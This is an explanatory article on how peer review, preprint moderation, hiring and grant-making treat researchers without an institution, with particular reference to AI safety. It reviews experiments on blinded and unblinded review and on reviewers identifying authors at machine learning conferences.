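# How peer review and hiring treat unaffiliated researchers, and what that means for AI safety research

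## Who counts as an unaffiliated researcher, and which gates must their work pass?

Most researchers work for a university, company or research institute, whose name appears on their papers. An unaffiliated, or independent, researcher has no such employer. Their work may be just as good, but they have to get it read, and perhaps funded, without an institution's name on it.

Preprints are papers that researchers make public before, or without, peer review (assessment by other researchers in the field). The staff and volunteers of preprint servers, the websites that host these papers, decide what to post. Conferences and journals decide what to publish, employers decide whom to hire, and funders decide whom to pay. The people who make these choices are short of time, and they can read an institution's name faster than anything else on the page.

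This matters especially in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because so much of it developed outside universities. The modern field owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which describes how the field and academia became separated, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". So its researchers built their own training programmes, found their own donors, and published on their own websites, such as LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum.

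AI safety researchers now also publish at the big conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of accepted papers, counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). A field with many contributors who lack the usual credentials is thus putting far more of its work through peer review that academics designed for each other.

### What "independent" covers

The term "unaffiliated" covers people in very different positions. Someone with no support does research in the evenings or lives on savings, and often has no colleague to read a draft.

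Someone on an individual grant also has no institution, but does have an income and the approval of a recognised funder. *May 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (2021) reports that a charitable fund supporting AI safety work gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world will arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth had no employer, but the fund's managers wrote that his work had already influenced top researchers in the field.

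A fellow on a short training programme temporarily has a desk, a mentor and an affiliation to list on papers. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* explains that fellows at MATS, one of the most competitive of these programmes, do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. After that, some are on their own again. In the 2024 survey behind *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 29% of the former fellows who responded described their current work as independent alignment research (alignment is the part of safety that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values).

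Members of small non-profits and online collectives have an affiliation, but one that a stranger may never have heard of. Transformer calls Alex Altair an independent researcher, yet he runs a team, Dovetail, which McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counts as an organisation with five full-time staff. Some researchers also place themselves in more than one category. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports 28 answers from 22 people on where they belong, because some ticked more than one box, including both academia and independent research.

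Most studies of reputation in peer review compare authors at famous institutions with authors at less famous ones. A lecturer at an obscure university still has an institutional email address, colleagues nearby and probably a former supervisor who sits on programme committees. It is reasonable to guess that a person with none of these is at a greater disadvantage than such a lecturer, but these studies don't test that.

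### One paper at four gates

Suppose a software engineer leaves her job, lives on savings, spends eight months finding out that a popular way of monitoring AI agents misses a certain kind of sabotage, and writes up the result.

She first submits her paper to arXiv, the preprint server that machine learning researchers use. Before her first submission in a subject area, she may need an endorsement from an established author, and arXiv's moderators then look over the paper. The endorser, the moderators and every later reader can see her name and her lack of an institution. Nobody is obliged to read a preprint. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. That helps authors who already have a following.

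Next she submits to a conference. In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest. She needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and ICLR warns that approval can take up to two weeks for a new profile without an institutional email address. NeurIPS (2026), another large conference, requires profiles to show current affiliations, which help its organisers spot conflicts of interest. The organisers therefore have information about her affiliation, or lack of one, even if no reviewer sees it.

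The organisers can desk-reject a paper, which means refusing it before any reviewer assesses it, for instance because it breaks the submission rules. ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections and 19,525 valid submissions, a ratio of about 4%. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers. The conference's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

How much those reviewers know about her depends on the system. Under single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are but authors do not know the reviewers. Under double-blind review, which ICLR uses, the organisers also hide the authors' names and institutions from the reviewers. *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) describes the long-running disagreement over which is better. Supporters of showing names argue that they help a reviewer put the work in perspective, while opponents reply that a reviewer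 who sees names may judge the author's past performance instead. Even under double-blind review, a reviewer can find the engineer's name by searching for the title if she has posted the paper on arXiv, which ICLR allows.

An area chair is the conference official who reads the reviews of a paper and recommends whether to accept it. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, the area chair explains the recommendation in a "meta-review" and answers to a senior area chair. Area chairs have little to decide when reviewers agree, and have the most discretion over borderline papers, whose scores do not settle whether they get in. Some conferences have let area chairs see authors' names and others have not, so the area chair judging a borderline paper may know who wrote it even when the review is called "double-blind".

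After review ends, ICLR adds the authors' names to every paper, including rejected ones. Its organisers reason that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind their paper in public. Being named on a rejected paper matters more to an engineer with no other papers than to a professor with fifty.

Then she applies for a job at a safety organisation, where she is usually no longer anonymous. The person hiring has her CV and can look up everything else. Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for Dovetail, told Transformer that his reaction to a stranger was "Well, now I have to vet you", while someone he already knew was "just so much easier". An applicant whom nobody knows needs something in place of a personal connection, such as a published paper, a mentor's reference or a place on a training programme. One such programme, MATS, had about 2,200 applicants for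 its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Some employers also set a work test, a sample task that they often mark without seeing the candidate's name.

If no job comes, she can apply for a grant and carry on alone. At the Long-Term Future Fund, fund managers decide on the applications assigned to them. A commenter in the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) guessed that managers explicitly estimate costs and benefits for only 5 to 20% of grants and judge the others by different methods. A track record is bound to weigh heavily in such judgements, and the managers openly cited Wentworth's. This makes sense for the funder, because past work is decent evidence that applicants will do what they propose. It puts people without a track record at a disadvantage, although *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* points out that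 the fund has also paid many people to move into a field before they could do productive work there. Some science funders get round the problem with a partial lottery, drawing winners at random from the proposals that reviewers consider good enough.

Passing one gate helps a researcher pass the next, because employers look for conference papers and funders look for earlier grants and fellowships. A small disadvantage at the start can therefore grow. The figures from any one gate also leave out everyone who gave up before reaching it.

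### Three explanations of an acceptance gap

If a conference accepted 30% of papers from famous laboratories and 20% of papers from unaffiliated authors, three different things could cause the gap, separately or together.

One possible explanation for the lower acceptance rate is that unaffiliated researchers' papers are weaker on average. A person working alone has nobody to catch a badly designed experiment in time, and may not be able to afford the computing power for a convincing one. Reviewers who judged every paper by the same standard would then still accept a smaller share of these papers.

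Another is that reviewers use reputation as a guess at quality, which economists call statistical discrimination: they judge one member of a group partly by the group's average. It need not involve any ill will. A reviewer with a few hours cannot rerun the experiments, so the impression that a paper makes is only a rough measure of how good it is, and a sensible reader corrects a rough measure with whatever else is known. In the simplest version,

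estimated quality = *r* × impression + (1 − *r*) × group average,

where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how reliable the impression is. Say that *r* is 0.75, that papers from famous laboratories average 6 out of 10, and that papers from unaffiliated authors average 4. Two papers each make an impression of 6. The reviewer's estimate for the laboratory's paper is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 6, and for the engineer's it is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. If the bar stands at 5.8, she is out.

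The remaining possibility is that reviewers mark down equal work for reasons unrelated to estimating its quality. They may distrust outsiders, or enjoy agreeing with famous people. Both this and statistical discrimination are forms of prestige bias, which means judging the same work better or worse because of the standing of its author or the author's institution.

Acceptance rates of 30% and 20% could reflect a true difference in quality or a biased reviewer judging two equally good sets of papers. Looking at how reviewers treat individual papers doesn't settle the question either. In the example above, the guess from reputation lowers the engineer's score by exactly half a point, whatever her paper is like. A reviewer who simply disliked amateurs and took off half a point would make the same decision on every paper. In both cases, the deduction changes the outcome only for papers near the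 bar, because an outstanding paper would still be accepted and a hopeless one would be rejected anyway.

The distinction still matters in practice, because the remedies are different. Hiding names does nothing for authors whose work is weaker, who would gain more from mentors and computing power. It does stop a reviewer from docking points out of snobbery. Where reviewers are guessing from reputation, hiding names protects the good outsider but also takes away information that was, on average, of some use, and a more reliable reading of the paper would shrink the problem without that cost. (In the formula, as *r* approaches 1 the group average drops out.)

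To learn more, researchers have to hold the paper fixed and vary what the reviewer knows. Tomkins, Heavlin and colleagues did this at a 2017 conference on web search, giving each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Because both pairs read the same paper, any systematic difference between their reviews has to come from the names. This design can detect prestige bias but can't show which kind it is. The study also compared top institutions with the rest, so it did not isolate people with no institution.

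An outcome test takes accepted or rejected work that received the same scores and compares how well each group's work does later. If accepted papers by unknown authors do better than accepted papers by famous ones, the unknown authors were probably held to a higher standard. But fame itself attracts citations, so a test that measures success by citations can miss a bias against unknown authors.

### How many safety researchers are unaffiliated

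Nobody knows precisely how many AI safety researchers are unaffiliated. The best recent estimate of the whole field is McAleese's, from September 2025, of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each after looking at their websites. Readers pointed out errors in both directions. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical researchers rather than the 10 listed, and one from a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The larger problem here is that counting by organisation misses nearly everyone who does not belong to one.

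McAleese's earlier count, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), is more helpful here. He went through roughly six months of Alignment Forum authors and counted those who worked at none of the organisations on his list. He estimated that there were about 80 (range 15 to 150) among 277 technical researchers, or 29%. This group included fellows on training programmes and master's and doctoral students, so the number with no affiliation was smaller. The count also left out anyone who had never posted on the Alignment Forum, which has its own entry gate.

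Studies of former fellows do not provide the missing data. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 people from nine programmes and estimated that around 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, but gave no separate figure for independent researchers.

The 2025 update has no row for independent researchers, though one reader of the 2022 post wrote that a better estimate of their number seemed "pretty important and tractable". The 2022 figures allow a rough estimate. That year there were 80 people in the leftover group for 197 inside organisations. Applying the same ratio to the 604 technical staff of 2025 gives about 245, and using the ends of the 2022 range gives anything from about 45 to 460. The ratio may well have fallen since 2022, because dozens of new organisations have opened and presumably hired some of these people. A fair guess for technical researchers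 with no institution is therefore between several dozen and a few hundred.

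## Do reviewers judge a paper differently when they can see who wrote it?

Most experiments since the 1980s have found that reviewers judge a paper more favorably when they can see that a famous author wrote it than when it is anonymous. Results are much more mixed on whether an obscure name or a less prestigious institution hurts an author's chances. In one large experiment, authors outside universities did better when reviewers could see who they were.

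### One paper under different names

The most direct test is to send reviewers the same text under different names. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different highly regarded journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which left nine to go through full review. The journals rejected eight of the nine, often citing serious flaws in method.

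Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a comparison group of articles under the original authors' names, so nobody knows how the nine would have done with those names attached. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If the second set of reviewers had rejected papers at that rate regardless of who wrote them, there would have been a 44% chance of their rejecting at least eight of the nine. This calculation harshly assumes that articles that had already passed review once were no better than the average submission. Still, inconsistency among reviewers could explain a good part of the result.

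Peters and Ceci replied that reviewers who decide at random would not agree with each other as closely as theirs did. As Snodgrass (2006) quotes them in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, the new reviewers agreed almost perfectly that the articles were unacceptable, and the original reviewers had "presumably" agreed almost perfectly that they were good. But Peters and Ceci observed this agreement only among the new reviewers and had to assume it among the original ones.

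Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a controlled test in 2016 at the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. They planted five subtle errors in it, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016). The journal sent the manuscript to 256 reviewers and got 119 reviews back, 62 from people who saw the names and 57 from people who did not.

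Reviewers who saw the authors' names liked the paper more. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compares several such studies with its own and gives a figure that works out to 3.1 times the odds of a favourable recommendation. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 3.1 would raise a 68% chance to 87%.

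Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that the journal had told potential reviewers a study would take place in the coming year and had let them opt out. Reviewers who knew this may have been more careful than usual, in which case the true effect is larger. The bigger limitation is that no reviewer saw the paper under an unknown author's name, so the experiment measures what two former presidents gain from being recognised but not what an engineer with no employer loses.

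*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) also tested the effect of showing an unknown author's name. The study used a real finance paper by two of its own researchers, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name.

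The cleanest comparison is among reviewers whose invitation didn't name an author. They agreed to review without knowing who wrote the paper, so the three groups should contain the same kinds of people, and only the name on the manuscript differed.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | "Reject" | "Accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
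| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The rejection rate was 26 percentage points lower when reviewers saw Smith's name than when they saw no name, and 17 points higher when they saw Inoua's. These large differences matter in practice because the journal had published 93% of the papers it asked authors to revise.

Reviewers who saw Inoua's name also gave lower marks for whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A busy reviewer might sensibly use reputation to guess whether an analysis is sound, but it is less clear why they would need it to judge a figure they can see. Huber and colleagues compare this pattern to the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences judgements about everything else.

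The 17-point penalty shrinks when the invitation to review also names the author, as it usually does at journals that show names. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of the people who replied agreed to review, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's judged it less harshly. With them as reviewers, Inoua still did somewhat worse than under full anonymity, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Conference reviewers who receive a batch of papers have less freedom to turn one down, so the 17-point penalty may be a better estimate for them.

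All this rests on one paper and one pair of names. Few authors in any field are as well known as Smith, and reviewers may have inferred other things from the two names, such as nationality. Huber and colleagues deliberately chose Smith and Inoua from the same university to keep institution out of the comparison, so their result is about personal fame.

Snodgrass describes an earlier experiment that did vary the institution. Mahoney and colleagues (1978) sent manuscripts to 68 volunteer reviewers from two psychology journals. Half the manuscripts appeared to come from a prestigious university and half from a little-known college. The institution made no significant difference to any of the ratings. With so few reviewers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as Smith's.

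### Names removed at an economics journal

A journal can also hide the names on some of its real submissions and see whose papers do worse. Rebecca Blank did this at the *American Economic Review* between 1987 and 1989, with 1,498 papers. An editorial assistant removed the author's name and affiliation from the title page of every other paper that arrived, and checked the first page for other clues to the author's identity.

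Blank (1991) found that referees were more critical, and acceptance rates lower, when referees did not know who the author was. Hiding the author's identity made little difference for economists at the top universities, or for those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Acceptance rates were lower under double-blind review for economists at universities just below the top and at "nonacademic institutions".

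Low-ranked universities gained little or nothing from anonymity in the experiment, and non-academics lost, but later accounts do not always make this clear. Tomkins and colleagues report the result accurately. Snodgrass presents the experiment as a demonstration of "status bias", which he defines as bias against unknown authors or institutions. He also reports that hiding names lowered acceptance rates by more than 7 percentage points for some of the groups between the top and the bottom. A reader who remembered only the label would wrongly conclude that anonymity had helped obscure authors.

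Blank's result for non-academics is the closest any of these experiments comes to a separate result for unaffiliated researchers, but the two groups are not very similar. Economists outside universities often work at central banks, government agencies and well-known research institutes, and hiding such an employer probably took away a useful credential. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be a researcher at a leading AI company, who has no university post but does have a well-known employer. Researchers with no employer have no such credential to lose, and we can't tell from Blank's result whether anonymity would help or hurt them.

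Another weakness of Blank's design is that each paper went through only one review system, so she was comparing different papers. The smaller the groups, the more chance differences between their papers can affect the results.

The journal adopted double-blind review after the experiment. Its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, said the board did so because double-blind review evidently changed which papers got in, even though the findings about bias were ambiguous. Laband quotes his explanation in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* In 2011 the American Economic Association went back to showing names, on the grounds that referees could now find authors with a search engine (Crooked Timber, *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review*, 2011).

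The journal *Functional Ecology* has since run a larger trial, randomly assigning about 3,700 submissions over three years to review with author names either visible or hidden. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) reports that visible names helped authors from wealthy countries and those with better English. This finding concerns countries and may or may not apply to institutions.

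### Two reviewers with names and two without

Unlike journal reviewers, conference reviewers typically say which papers they would like to read, receive a batch of papers and review them all by one deadline. Tomkins and colleagues designed their experiment, mentioned earlier, around this process at WSDM 2017, a web search conference.

They split the reviewers at random into two groups of 121. Both groups then "bid", marking the papers they wanted to review. One group saw the authors' names beside the titles and the other saw only the titles, but both could open the abstract and the paper. The conference's software then assigned two reviewers from each group to every paper. The manuscripts had no names on them, but the reviewing system showed the first group who the authors were. Once the reviews were in, the experiment stopped and everyone could see the names for the discussion. Of the 500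 papers that completed the process, 453 had all four reviews and 47 had three.

To find out whether names swayed the reviewers who saw them, Tomkins and colleagues needed some measure of how good each paper was. They used the average verdict of the two reviewers who had not seen the names. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome was a positive score ("accept" or "strong accept") from one reviewer who had seen the names:

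log(odds) = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.74 × top company + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + smaller terms

Quality is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely papers differ. Each label equals 1 if it applies to the paper and 0 otherwise. A "top company" was Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, a "top university" was one of the top 50 in computer science, and a "famous author" had at least 100 papers, plus three at earlier WSDM conferences. The smaller terms included the authors' country and whether any author was a woman, and none was statistically significant.

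The formula predicts the logarithm of the odds, so raising *e* to the power of each number gives a multiplier. A top university multiplied the odds by 1.58 (*e* to the power 0.46), a famous author by 1.63, and a top company by 2.10. A top university's name raised the odds as much as making the paper 0.57 standard deviations better, and a top company's name as much as making it 0.92 standard deviations better.

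Odds multipliers are easy to misread, so it helps to convert one. WSDM accepted 15.6% of submissions, according to the version that Tomkins and colleagues published in a journal, *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017). For a paper with a 15.6% chance:

- the odds are 0.156 ÷ 0.844 = 0.185
- with a top university's name, they become 0.185 × 1.58 = 0.292
- as a probability, that is 0.292 ÷ 1.292 = 22.6%

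The name adds 7 percentage points, which raises the paper's chance of acceptance by 45%, less than the 58% a reader might infer from the multiplier. This is only an illustration, because the multiplier describes one reviewer's score, whereas acceptance also depended on the other reviewers, a discussion and the programme chairs. The 15.6% is also an average over all papers, so it already includes those from top universities.

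Seeing names did not make reviewers more generous overall. The average score was −2.07 from reviewers who saw names and −1.90 from those who did not, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. If the regression is right, seeing names mostly shifted reviewers' approval toward papers from top institutions and away from all others.

### What survives the statistical criticism

The regression may be wrong. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that this kind of test can indicate a bias that doesn't exist. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but in their simulations, under conditions they considered plausible, it did so at least 50% of the time.

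The main problem is that the regression measures quality by the average score of only two reviewers. At WSDM, the scores of the two reviewers who had not seen the names had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Suppose that papers from top universities really are better, averaging 6 out of 10 against 4 for the rest, and that the two reviewers' average is only half reliable, so that *r* is 0.5 in the formula for statistical discrimination given earlier. Among papers with an average score of 5, those from top universities would then be worth 5.5 on average and the others 4.5. A careful reviewer who ignores the names will still prefer the first group, because those papers are better. But the regression treats all of them as 5s, so it attributes the difference to the university's name.

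Collecting more papers makes this worse, because the leftover difference in quality is real and a larger sample makes a statistically significant result more likely.

Stelmakh and colleagues raised four other problems. The formula assumes that the log odds rise in a straight line with quality, and if they don't, part of the effect of quality can appear as an effect of affiliation. It also assumes that one reviewer's verdicts on several papers are independent, although some reviewers are harsher than others. Reviewers who could see names also saw them when bidding on papers, so a Google paper was more likely to reach someone who wanted to read one. Finally, the software did not assign papers to reviewers at random.

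The problem with bidding matters less to an author than to a statistician, because if showing names sends famous people's papers to enthusiastic reviewers, it helps those people even if no reviewer's judgement changes. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged that bidding could explain part of their result.

Stelmakh and colleagues wrote that they were neither proving nor disproving bias among the WSDM reviewers, and they tried their own, more cautious tests on simulated data. So the direction of the effect may well be right, but the multipliers of 1.58, 1.63 and 2.10 are unreliable and could be too high.

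The objection doesn't apply to one WSDM finding, which relies on the random split of reviewers and needs no measure of quality. Reviewers who saw names bid on 19.9 papers on average, and the others bid on 24.9. Tomkins and colleagues also found that the bids of reviewers who saw names leaned towards top universities and companies. To show this, they had to adjust for each paper's appeal by counting the bids it got from the other group, which works out at about six per paper. Six bids are also a rough measure, so the objection does apply to this second finding.

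A later experiment with a cleaner design provides better support. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, studied 657 submissions to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, in 2019. Uchida randomly divided the 245 reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not, then assigned every submission two reviewers from each group, chosen at random within its subfield, so that nobody could pick papers based on who wrote them.

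On Cosyne's ten-point scale, reviewers who saw names scored applicants from the top 20 institutions 0.79 points above those from lower-ranked ones. Reviewers who saw no names still scored them 0.54 points higher. Hiding the names therefore narrowed the gap by about 0.25 points, or roughly a third. The rest of the gap came from what was in the submissions, or at least from what reviewers thought of them. Uchida calls the reduction significant in the summary, but in the detailed results, after a correction for testing several traits at once, a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

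Anonymity also made little difference to whether applicants from lower-ranked institutions got in. Uchida calculated that they would have been 18 percentage points less likely to be accepted if only the reviewers who saw names had counted, and 17 points less likely if only the other reviewers had. Cosyne accepted about 60% of submissions that year, and scores changed mostly for papers well above the bar, so the changes would have mattered more at a stricter conference. Students gained much more from anonymity, which cut their disadvantage from 12 points to 1.

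*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (Seeber and Bacchelli, 2017) examined 21,535 articles from 71 leading computer science conferences. People new to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see authors' names than where names were hidden. Newcomers are a fair stand-in for unknown authors. But the study is observational, and conferences choose their own review system, so those that hide names may also be more welcoming to outsiders in other ways.

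There is strong evidence that reviewers favor famous authors, but at best moderate evidence that they penalize authors at less prestigious institutions. The WSDM figures seem to overstate that penalty.

### Do names help reviewers choose better papers?

If names help reviewers put work in perspective, reviewers who see them should be better at picking papers that turn out well.

Uchida checked this by looking up every Cosyne submission five years later. The papers that would have been accepted with names hidden had been cited about as often as those that would have been accepted with names visible, and the results rule out an average difference of more than 5 citations. This was despite fame attracting citations, which should have favoured the reviewers who could see names.

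Uchida also tried to find out why names mattered, which most of these experiments can't show. In a second round in 2024, reviewers predicted how often each submission's paper would be cited and whether it would be published, and rated other things such as how engaging the talk would be. Much of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers expecting them to give worse talks, and some came from mistaken beliefs about their papers. None of these beliefs explained the gap between institutions. Uchida concludes that this gap fits a plain preference for top-ranked institutions or a dislike of the others, which in the terms used earlier is prejudice rather than statistical discrimination. But Uchida reached this conclusion by elimination, and the gap itself was hard to distinguish from chance.

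In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reviewers' scores predicted eventual publication about equally well whether or not reviewers could see authors' names. They studied 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, randomly assigning more than 100 reviewers to blinded or unblinded review. Each submission got at least three reviews of each kind. Among the papers accepted as talks, neither kind of score predicted how good the talk was or how many people came.

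The two systems did favour different people. Reviewers who saw names were kinder to papers with senior co-authors and harder on Asian first authors than on white ones. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students, whereas Cosyne's reviewers had marked students down. Who benefits from a visible name seems to depend a good deal on the field, so these results may not apply to AI safety.

The noise in the ratings surprised Pleskac most. Only 40% of the submissions that one system rated highest were also among the highest-rated under the other. If each system had picked its top quarter, for example, two random lists would share about 25% of their papers, and two perfectly reliable panels that ignored names would share all of them. An overlap of 40% would then be much closer to chance than to full agreement.

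Two panels that both saw no names would also have disagreed about many papers, since each consists of only a few people with their own tastes, so the 60% difference in the programme can't all be attributed to names. NeurIPS, for instance, found a lot of disagreement when it put the same papers before two committees. To isolate the effect of names, one would have to compare the 40% overlap with the overlap between two panels working under the same system. Pleskac told INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, that differences between individual reviewers were "by far the strongest effect we saw" (INFORMS, *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, 2025).

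For the engineer with her paper on monitoring AI agents, this means that she can infer little about bias, or about her paper, from a single rejection. But even a modest bias matters because, unlike luck, it works against her with every submission. Resubmitting helps, but it doesn't close the gap. Suppose two equally good authors each submit a paper to three conferences in turn, with the acceptance rates from the WSDM example, 22.6% for the author from a famous university and 15.6% for the other. If the decisions are independent, the first author gets in somewhere 54% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

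### Where authors without an institution appear in the data

None of these experiments reports a separate result for people with no institution.

| Experiment | How it dealt with authors who had no institution |
|---|---|
| Peters and Ceci | Gave every invented author an invented institution |
| Blank | Reported one result for all "nonacademic institutions" |
| Okike and colleagues | Used two eminent surgeons as the only authors |
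| Tomkins and colleagues | Counted them as non-academic, along with companies, governments and non-profits |
| Huber and colleagues | Used two authors at the same university |
| Pleskac and colleagues | Reported results by career stage, race and gender |
| Uchida | Put 14.9% of applicants under "not university" and 1.1% under "unknown" |

Only Tomkins and colleagues explicitly mention unaffiliated authors, in a list of what counts as non-academic. They counted a paper as academic if more than half of its authors worked at academic institutions, which was true of 370 of the 500. Being academic multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.07, which is practically no effect, but the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with a sizeable advantage in either direction. The other 130 papers also came from a very mixed group, so any wariness of people with no employer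 could have been cancelled out by any respect for government laboratories.

Uchida's "unknown" category contains about seven submissions, which would be far too few to support any conclusion even if all of them came from people with no institution. Cosyne's reviewers also saw only the authors' names and had to work out the institutions themselves, so an applicant with no institution would have looked the same to them as anyone else they didn't recognize.

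## Does double-blind review at machine learning conferences hide the author?

Double-blind review hides the author from most reviewers, but not all. More than a third of submissions to the largest machine learning conferences are on arXiv under their authors' names before the conference decides on them, and some reviewers search for them. ICLR is the best place to see whether this matters because it publishes the reviews of every paper, including rejected ones. Evidence from ICLR suggests that well-known institutions have a small advantage, mainly among borderline papers that were already online.

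### What changed when ICLR hid the names

ICLR's reviewers could see who had written a paper until the conference began hiding authors' names in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) studied what happened after the change in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, using 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. They ranked papers by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work, and divided each year's papers into thirds.

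Scores for the top third of authors fell when reviewers could no longer see the names. Scores for the other two thirds did not change detectably, so little-known authors did better only relative to famous ones. In *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, a plain-language summary, Sun suggests that reviewers give famous researchers higher scores and treat everyone else as more or less anonymous even when they can see the names. That fits the earlier experiments, which showed the benefit of a famous name much more clearly than the harm of an obscure one.

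Most of the link between reputation and scores remained after the change. In 2017, papers by the most cited authors scored an average of 0.92 points higher (on a ten-point scale) than papers by the least cited. Under double-blind review the gap was 0.82 points, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Acceptance rates didn't change detectably either. Sun and colleagues think this is because many papers by top authors scored high enough to be accepted even without the premium. But they counted papers that ICLR only invited to a workshop as accepted, which put the acceptance rate at about 50%, and the premium might have mattered more at a stricter cutoff.

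Reviewers also disagreed with each other more once they couldn't see names. Some of their earlier agreement may have come from seeing famous names rather than from the content of the papers.

There is some evidence that ICLR's decisions improved. Papers it rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that it rejected fewer good papers. However, authors also changed when they released their work. The share of papers that first appeared in public after the decision rose from 12% to 55%, and a paper released after a rejection may attract fewer readers.

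A change to ICLR's scoring scale may have reduced the advantage of a good reputation more than hiding names did. In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten possible scores with four, which left reviewers less room to add a small bonus for a name they liked. Before the change, being ten percentiles lower in reputation was associated with a 3-point lower acceptance rate. Afterwards the difference was about 1.8 points. Sun calls the change about four times as effective as hiding names, but the effect of hiding names was indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio means little.

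### How reviewers find out who wrote a paper

The easiest way for a reviewer to identify an author is to search online for the paper's title. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which is similar to ICLR, and a smaller conference on economics and computation. At ICML, 36% of the 753 reviewers who replied admitted deliberately searching online for a paper they were reviewing. At the smaller conference, 42% of the 97 who replied did.

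Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and the true share could be higher than 36% if people who break the blind are reluctant to say so. But the question was whether they had searched for *any* of the papers they were reviewing, so the chance that a particular reviewer looked up a particular paper is lower than 36%.

Other reviewers have already seen the paper. When ICML assigned reviewers a paper that was on arXiv, they had seen it before in 8.4% of cases, or 10.9% for papers from the top ten ranks of institutions and 7.2% for the rest. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post early. By posting a preprint of her paper on monitoring AI agents, the engineer would give up some anonymity for perhaps a one in fourteen chance that a given reviewer in her area has noticed it. Her chance is probably lower, because the 7.2% group includes many good universities.

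Reviewers can also guess who wrote a paper. Rastogi and colleagues cite a study of three double-blind conferences in which 14% to 30% of reviews included a guess at the authors, and 72% to 85% of those guesses got at least one name right. Together, these figures imply that somewhere between 10% and 26% of all reviews correctly named an author. Reviewers guess the names of researchers they know, so this mostly exposes established authors.

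In November 2025, names leaked on a much larger scale through a bug in OpenReview that let outsiders retrieve the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR learned of the bug on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then, someone had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's papers, and the data was circulating online. People may have been exploiting the bug since 11 November.

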